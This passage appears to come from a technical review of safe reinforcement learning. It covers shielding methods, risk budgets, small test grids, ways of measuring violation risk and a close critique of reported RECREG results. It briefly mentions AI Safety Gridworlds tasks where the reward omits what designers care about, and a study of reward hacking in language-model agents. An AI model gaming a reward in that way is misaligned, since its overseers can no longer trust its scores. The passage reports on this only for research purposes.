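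The shield first removes unsafe actions from the baseline and spreads their probability equally over the safe ones. It then stops the improvement step from giving any probability back to the unsafe actions. Suppose the baseline goes left with probability 0.5, waits with 0.3 and goes right with 0.2, and the shield blocks left. The shielded baseline waits with probability 0.55 and goes right with 0.45. If the data has too few records of going right to improve on the baseline there, the final policy has to keep that action's probability at 0.45.

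That is more than twice the original share of an action about which the data contain little information. The usual masking, which rescales the probabilities of the safe actions, would have given this action 0.40.

The team ran the method 1,000 times on each of four tasks: random MDPs, a boat that drifts towards a waterfall, an 8 × 8 frozen lake with holes, and a *Pac-Man* maze with about 118,000 states. Shielded versions of SPIBB and of a second algorithm earned more reward than the unshielded versions when the dataset was small, and the difference mostly disappeared with more data. In *Pac-Man*, the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size.

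Part of this advantage probably comes from the list of bad states and the transition graph, since the unshielded algorithms had no comparable information. With few records, the intervals provide almost no information, so the shield mainly reflects that list and graph. On the frozen lake, small datasets led to shielded policies that avoided the holes but also failed to reach the goal.

The evidence about safety is indirect. Bad states gave negative rewards and all other states gave zero or more. Galesloot and colleagues took a negative average return as a sign of unsafe behaviour. A policy that reaches the goal nine times for every fall can have a positive average, so the results don't show whether the policies stayed within θ. In the random MDPs, even the shielded policies started with average returns slightly below zero.

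### A budget checked by a learned critic

*ProSh* uses neither a model nor a record collected in advance. It limits expected discounted cost, not the probability of harm, and it relies on a cost critic that learns the lowest future cost the agent could achieve after each action. The agent carries a remaining budget as part of its state. At each step, the program does the following:

1. The policy proposes a probability and a cost budget for every action.
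2. The shield raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate for that action.
3. If the average of these budgets, discounted by one step, fits within the remaining budget, the proposal stands.
4. Otherwise, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the average fits.
5. After the move, the new remaining budget is the critic's estimate for the new state plus any surplus the policy had assigned to the action.

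The shield changes a distribution over actions, so it can allow a risky action some of the time. Suppose the policy in Version A chooses *short* with probability 0.8, the budget is 0.05 and there is no discounting. Without the shield, the average cost would be 0.08. The shield gives *long* a weight of 0.375 and keeps 0.625 of the original distribution, which lowers the probability of *short* to 0.5. The resulting policy is the optimal one from the linear program.

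The calculation is only as good as the critic. If the critic puts the risk of *short* at 0.08 instead of 0.1, the same shield permits it 62.5% of the time and the true risk is 0.0625. Over many steps such errors add up. Where *ProSh* discusses the critic's accuracy, it gives the possible excess over the budget as

γ · Δ/(1 − γ)

where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor for costs. For an error of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.099. The main safety theorem has an extra factor of 2, which makes it 0.198. An excess of that size hardly matters for a budget of 10, but it would swamp the crossing's threshold of 0.05.

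The bound holds throughout training, but an untrained critic can have a large error, so early on the bound may permit almost any cost. The designer can leave a margin by starting the agent with a smaller budget. If the critic is tabular and the agent explores enough, the error goes to zero and the agent is safe in the limit.

Exploration adds another term to the bound. If the agent takes a random action on 1% of its steps, costs are at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, this term is about 50, while the discounted cost of any policy is at most 100.

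The surplus in the last step is the same for every state the agent might reach, so the agent cannot save its allowance for the states where using it would earn the most reward. For this reason, the proof that shielding preserves the best policy covers only deterministic environments. If a hallway leads at random to one of two rooms, and a dangerous action earns a high reward in only one of them, the agent has the same surplus whichever room it enters.

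The published tests used six simulated robot tasks with continuous actions and three runs each. The agent kept its average cost below the limit throughout training in the two speed-limited tasks, and after a few steps in the two circling tasks. In the two tasks with hazards around a goal, it sometimes exceeded the limit, though by less than every other method except PPO-Saute, which earned very little reward there. An untrained robot moves slowly, so staying under a speed limit early in training is weak evidence of a good shield. A discrete agent could use the same rule for mixing distributions, but a tabular agent would have to round the remaining budget, which is continuous.

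## How the methods are tested on small discrete tasks

On a grid with a few hundred squares, a researcher can calculate an agent's risk exactly and compare it with the measured risk. If the two differ, there is a mistake in the theory, the code or the measurement. Such a grid resembles few real machines, but larger simulations seldom allow this check.

### Cliffs and frozen lakes

Two of the most common test grids come with Gymnasium, a standard Python library of reinforcement learning environments. In the cliff task, the agent must get from one bottom corner of a 4 × 12 grid to the other, with a cliff between them. Each step gives a reward of −1. A step over the edge gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start.

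The smaller frozen lake has 16 squares, four of them holes. The agent moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and slips to each side a third of the time. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and falling into a hole ends the episode. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) uses a similar 16-square grid with fire in place of holes.

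In the two Gymnasium tasks, the agent observes only which square it is on. The tasks provide no separate safety signal, so the researcher has to label the cliff or the holes as bad states and add a cost for entering them.

The frozen lake also shows why a violation count is not enough to judge a method. Without a time limit, the policy that reaches the goal most often succeeds in 14 of 17 episodes, about 82%, and falls in the rest. An absolute shield would confine the agent to the top row, where it can push against the wall forever and slip only sideways. From every other square, an unlucky series of slips can end in a hole whatever the agent does. The shielded agent would therefore avoid every fall but never reach the goal.

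### Tasks with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine tasks on grids of at most 10 × 10 squares. The agent moves in four directions for up to 100 steps. In most tasks it receives a reward of −1 per step and +50 for reaching the goal. Each task also has a performance score that is hidden from the agent. The score differs from the reward in five of the tasks, which test what an agent does when its reward leaves out something the designer cares about.

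In one test task, a box blocks the way to the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that on a 6 × 6 grid, pushing the box straight down into a corner, where it gets stuck, earns a reward of 45 but a performance score of 35. A detour that pushes the box sideways earns 43 on both. The agent and the box have at most 36 × 35 = 1,260 joint positions, so computing a shield would be easy. But the designer would first have to list the stuck positions as bad states, and the task is meant to test agents when nobody has done so.

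The island task is closer to ordinary safe reinforcement learning. A robot has to reach a goal without entering the water, which would break it and end the episode. The robot observes its distance to the nearest water and must keep that distance above zero, even while it is learning. The performance score equals the reward, so the task has no hidden safety criterion.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of small network on it, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but both entered the water more than 100 times during training because neither had a mechanism for using the distance signal. Their final returns would not have revealed these entries. The researchers also discarded the worst quarter of their 20 runs to reduce variance, which is questionable in a safety test because the discarded runs may be the most dangerous.

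In another task, a bridge across lava shifts by one square after training. The average return on the changed map was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, and some agents ran straight into the lava. A shield computed for the old map would not have helped, because it would have treated the new lava as floor.

Researchers still use these tasks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents earned average rewards of about 46 on the island task and −34 on the lava task. In the 2019 paper with the fire grid, the agent saw the island as a 32 × 32 pixel image. It had to process 1,024 numbers for a world with fewer than 100 squares, so a task that is small for a shield can still be hard for a network.

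### The MASA-Safe-RL tasks

MASA-Safe-RL is a library of tasks and constraints built on the Gymnasium interface. Goodall, Adalat and colleagues (2025) describe it as very early-stage in *MASA Safe RL Docs*. It supports cost budgets, limits on the probability of harm, and rules written as automata. Goodall and Belardinelli used the following MASA-Safe-RL tasks to test RECREG, the method with a task policy and a backup policy.

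| Task | States | Steps per episode | Violation | Required probability of no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 20 | 40 | the data buffer runs empty | 0.96 |
| Bridge crossing, first map | 400 | 400 | entering lava | 0.95 |
| Bridge crossing, second map | 400 | 400 | entering lava | 0.99 |
| Small bomb grid | 81 | 100 | breaking one of two rules about bombs | 0.95 |
| Large bomb grid | 225 | 250 | breaking one of three rules about bombs | 0.99 |
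| MiniPacman | 8,124 | 100 | meeting the ghost | 0.99 |

Each rule about bombs is tested separately, so there are nine tests. The first rule bans bomb squares. The second allows them but requires the agent to stay for one more step after arriving. The third gives the agent ten steps after reaching a bomb to get to a particular kind of square and stay there for two steps. The automaton for the third rule has 22 states, so the large grid has 225 × 22 = 4,950 combined states under that rule.

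All the tasks involve chance. The agent slips on 4% of its moves in the bridge tasks and 10% in the bomb grids, and the ghost moves at random 60% of the time. In media streaming, a packet leaves the buffer with probability 0.7 at each step. The agent can add a packet with probability 0.9 and a penalty of 1, or with probability 0.1 and no penalty, so reward and safety conflict.

The agent learns from experience when it has broken a rule. Only methods that need a model also receive the transition probabilities.

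### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what a designer needs to know:

- the average return per episode
- the number of training episodes with a violation
- the probability of a violation under the finished policy
- the share of steps on which the shield overrides the agent
- the computing time, both before training and per step

Two agents can end training with the same probability of a violation but commit different numbers of violations along the way. Suppose both train for 1,000 episodes on Version B of the crossing and end up going long and then short. One does this from the start and falls about 100 times. The other goes short twice in each of the first 500 episodes and falls about 145 times. Both finish with a return of 14 and a risk of 0.10.

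The override share shows what the learner would do without its shield. Under an absolute shield in Version A, an agent that always proposes *short* and an agent that always proposes *long* both earn 4 and never fall, but the shield overrides the *short* agent on every step and never overrides the *long* agent. An agent with a mask cannot propose unsafe actions, so researchers can instead report the share of actions the mask permits, much as Heck and colleagues did for their shields.

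Masking can speed up or slow down learning. In *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021), masking one unsafe square left the agent with fewer states to explore but made it learn more slowly. The suggested explanation is that fewer paths led to the states it needed to reach.

Computing time depends most on how a method checks risk. On MiniPacman, the exact and model-free modes of RECREG ran at about 2,600 steps per second. The model-based mode ran at about 250 steps per second when it calculated the risk from its learned model, and 27 when it simulated 10,000 paths for each check. At those speeds, a million training steps take about six minutes, 67 minutes and ten hours respectively.

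### Calculating the risk of a finished policy

For a small task, nobody has to estimate the final violation probability by running episodes. Let f(s) be the probability that a fixed policy π ever reaches a bad state from state s. It is 1 in a bad state and 0 in any state from which the policy can never reach one. In every other state:

f(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′)

Because the policy fixes the action probabilities, the equations for its risk don't need the minimum over actions that appears in the equation for minimal risk. They are therefore linear, with one equation and one unknown per state.

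Suppose a path has two icy squares. From the first, the agent reaches the second with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1. From the second, it reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and slips back to the first with probability 0.2. The equations are:

- f₁ = 0.1 + 0.9 f₂
- f₂ = 0.2 f₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives f₁ = 0.1/0.82, or about 0.122, and f₂ is about 0.024. The 4 × 4 frozen lake has 11 such equations, and solving them for the policy that succeeds most often gives a risk of exactly 3/17 at the start. MiniPacman has about 8,000 equations, which a computer can still solve routinely.

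The calculation needs the true transition probabilities, but a researcher can train an agent that knows nothing about the task and use them only to evaluate it. The method also works for a policy saved halfway through training and for a small network, since the researcher can compute the network's action probabilities in every state.

If the policy depends on anything besides the current state, the equations have to include it. In media streaming, an agent whose choices depend on the time step has 20 × 40 = 800 combinations of buffer level and step. A shield that tracks a remaining risk budget adds another variable.

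### What a count of violations can show

When there are too many states for exact calculation, researchers run episodes and count violations. If n independent episodes contain none, the 95% upper bound on the risk is the value p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 300 episodes, this is about 1%. The bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that the risk is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. One violation in 300 episodes raises the bound to about 1.6%.

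An agent that makes good use of its risk budget is especially hard to certify from sampled episodes, because its risk is close to the threshold. If the true risk is 0.009 and the threshold is 0.01, the upper confidence bound on the risk typically takes about 24,000 episodes to fall below the threshold. The exact calculation avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on sampling.

Episodes from the same training run are not independent evidence about the learning method, because they all use nearly the same policy. Suppose ten training runs each produce 100 episodes without a violation. The 1,000 episodes put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the average risk of a violation per episode for these ten policies. But ten safe runs are still compatible with a method that produces an unsafe policy in up to 26% of runs.

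### The RECREG comparison

Goodall and Belardinelli trained every method ten times with different random seeds and averaged the last 100 training episodes of each run. Their baselines were:

- Q-learning without any safety mechanism
- Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations
- LCRL, which builds the safety rule into the rewards
- SEM, an exploration mask that learns which actions lead towards danger
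- Recovery RL
- PPO and TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier
- CPO

The next table covers four of the nine tests, including the large bomb grid with its third rule. Each cell gives the return and the share of episodes without a violation.

| Method | Media streaming (0.96) | Bridge, first map (0.95) | Large bomb grid, third rule (0.99) | MiniPacman (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.02, 0.000 | 0.30, 0.368 | 32.7, 0.000 | 0.99, 0.396 |
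| Fixed penalty | −22.3, 0.975 | 1.00, 0.998 | 22.4, 0.947 | 0.93, 0.883 |
| LCRL | −19.0, 0.438 | 0.30, 0.368 | 17.1, 0.504 | 0.99, 0.396 |
| SEM | −40.0, 1.000 | 0.92, 0.927 | 14.8, 0.022 | 0.98, 0.386 |
| PPO with multiplier | −25.0, 0.990 | 0.00, 0.959 | 19.1, 0.968 | 0.98, 0.891 |
| TRPO with multiplier | −24.1, 0.986 | 0.00, 0.939 | 21.3, 0.979 | 0.98, 0.894 |
| CPO | −23.2, 0.957 | 0.00, 0.982 | 11.3, 0.974 | 0.49, 0.973 |
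| RECREG, model-free | −21.7, 0.961 | 1.00, 0.998 | 26.5, 0.979 | 0.91, 0.894 |
| RECREG, model-based | −22.9, 0.985 | 1.00, 0.998 | 23.2, 0.996 | 0.06, 0.984 |

RECREG did best in media streaming, where its model-free mode had the highest return of any method that met the target. SEM also met the target, but only by taking the faster, penalized action on all 40 steps.

On easier tasks, a fixed penalty did as well or better. It matched RECREG on the first bridge map. On the small bomb grid, it earned almost the full reward of 1 under both rules, while the model-free mode earned 0.91 and 0.94. Safety was at least 99.6% in all of these cases. The theory predicts this for tasks where one deterministic policy is both safe and nearly optimal.

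Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that both modes reach the required safety in almost all cases, with deviations mainly in larger state spaces. But in their tables, each mode's average reached the listed target in only five of the nine tests, compared with four for the fixed penalty. On MiniPacman, the model-free mode broke the rule in about one episode in ten, when the limit was one in a hundred. The model-based mode was much safer but hardly ever collected the food.

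Some of the shortfalls depend on which target applied. The results tables list a target of 0.99 for the large bomb grid, but the task description gives 0.975. The step limit listed for Recovery RL on that grid is 0.0001, which is 0.025 (1 − 0.975) divided by 250 steps, so the agents may well have trained with the looser target. In that case, the model-free mode met eight of the nine targets.

Sorting results into passes and failures can also mislead. On the second bridge map, many designers would prefer plain Q-learning, which failed, to the model-free mode, which passed. Q-learning earned 0.986 with a safety of 0.986, just short of the required 0.99. The model-free mode had a safety of 0.995 but earned only 0.665 on average, with a large variation between runs.

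### RECREG against the risk-budget shield

A second comparison was against the shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues that lets the agent divide its risk budget among the possible next states. Both methods received the exact transition probabilities. The safety figures include standard errors.

| Task | Target | RECREG exact, return | RECREG exact, safety | Risk-budget shield, return | Risk-budget shield, safety |
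|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 ± 0.009 | −26.0 | 0.990 ± 0.005 |
| Bridge, first map | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 ± 0.011 |
| Large bomb grid, third rule | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 ± 0.002 | 19.0 | 0.985 ± 0.006 |
| MiniPacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 ± 0.002 | 0.966 | 0.993 ± 0.003 |

RECREG's estimated safety in media streaming is 0.951, just below its target of 0.96. The risk-budget shield's estimated safety on the bomb grid is 0.985, just below its target of 0.99. If the true safety were exactly at the target, 1,000 independent episodes would give an estimate this low or lower about 9% of the time for RECREG and about 8% of the time for the shield. The results are therefore compatible with both guarantees, but they don't confirm them.

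RECREG's theorem covers fixed budgets for each step, but the experiments appear to use the variant that carries unspent risk forward, for which the total risk can exceed the threshold. The shortfall in media streaming may therefore not be due to chance. The task has only 20 states, so an exact calculation could check this.

RECREG had a higher return than the risk-budget shield in all four tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the shield's larger set of actions, which makes learning harder. In theory, the shield allows the best policy within the threshold, so its lower returns must come from the learning algorithm, the rounding of budgets or the settings.

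The risk-budget shield may have lost some of its return in media streaming because it was trained under a stricter risk limit than the task required. The only limit listed for the shield is 0.01, although media streaming allows 0.04 and the first bridge map allows 0.05. The shield's measured safety in media streaming was 0.990, exactly what a limit of 0.01 would produce.

### How fair the comparison is

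The tables of results have no row for Recovery RL, although it is the baseline closest to RECREG.

The Q-learning methods also received extra updates, which the listed settings for CPO, PPO and TRPO do not include. After each real step, the program updated the table for every state of the rule's automaton, as if the agent had been in that state. On the large bomb grid, RECREG learned slowly and was much less safe without these updates.

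CPO and the two multiplier methods had a budget on expected cost, but were graded on the probability of a violation, as reported in the tables. Plain Q-learning earned the full reward on the small bomb grid while breaking the first rule every time, so episodes in the bomb grids continue after a violation. One episode may therefore produce several units of cost, which would make the budget stricter than the probability limit.

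LCRL may not have had a working penalty in some tasks. Its scores match plain Q-learning's to three decimal places on both bridge maps and MiniPacman. According to MASA-Safe-RL's *Tabular Safe RL Baselines*, the library assigns a violation a value of r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is a setting for the lowest reward. Rewards in these three tasks are never negative. If r_min was set to zero to match, LCRL received no penalty for a violation beyond losing the chance of a reward.

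The fixed-penalty baseline also depends on tuning. The researchers chose the penalty from 1, 10 and 100, and used 10 in every environment except media streaming. In a separate test on the large bomb grid, one change to the cost signal improved both the baseline's safety and its return, while another made the agent so cautious that it earned no reward.

The evaluation also included episodes in which the agents were still exploring. Under one of the two exploration rules, a Q-learning agent took a random action on 5% of its steps, or about 12 random actions per episode on the large bomb grid. RECREG's shield checks those actions, but the fixed-penalty agent executes them unchecked. The tables are therefore good evidence about safety late in training, but weaker evidence about the finished policies.

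The model-based mode did not meet the conditions of its theorem. Its listed settings, an error of 0.0005 and a failure probability of 0.0001, would require about 79 million simulated paths per check, but the experiments used 8,124. With 8,124 paths, the same formula guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.05, which is larger than the whole risk budget in most of the tasks.

Goodall and Belardinelli co-wrote the risk-budget shield and the library as well as RECREG. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), a conference tutorial from the same group, also uses the library, with MiniPacman as its running example. The shared authorship makes a faulty version of the rival shield less likely. But one group chose the tasks, the settings and the grading, so a rerun by other researchers would be more convincing than more results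 from the same group. The tasks are public, and other researchers could calculate risks instead of counting violations wherever the finished policy is simple enough.

### From small tasks to large ones

Small tasks help expose mistakes in a proof or a program. If a shield is meant to guarantee a risk of at most 0.01 but the calculated risk is 0.03, something is wrong, and the cause is easiest to find in a 20-state task. A correct result shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but gives little evidence of how hard those assumptions are to satisfy in a larger world.

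In MiniPacman, RECREG earned a reward of 0.995 and was 99.7% safe when given the transition probabilities. Without them, it had to give up either safety or nearly all of the reward, even though the task has only 8,124 states, which fit easily in a table.

Goodall and Belardinelli also tried a version of RECREG on *Seaquest*, using a neural network that estimates risk by predicting what will happen next from the screen images. The tabular guarantees carry over only if that network is accurate enough. Over five runs, the shield reduced the violation rate by 86% for a rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. For a second rule, which combined limits on surfacing, oxygen and collisions, the reduction was only 16%, which variation between runs could explain.
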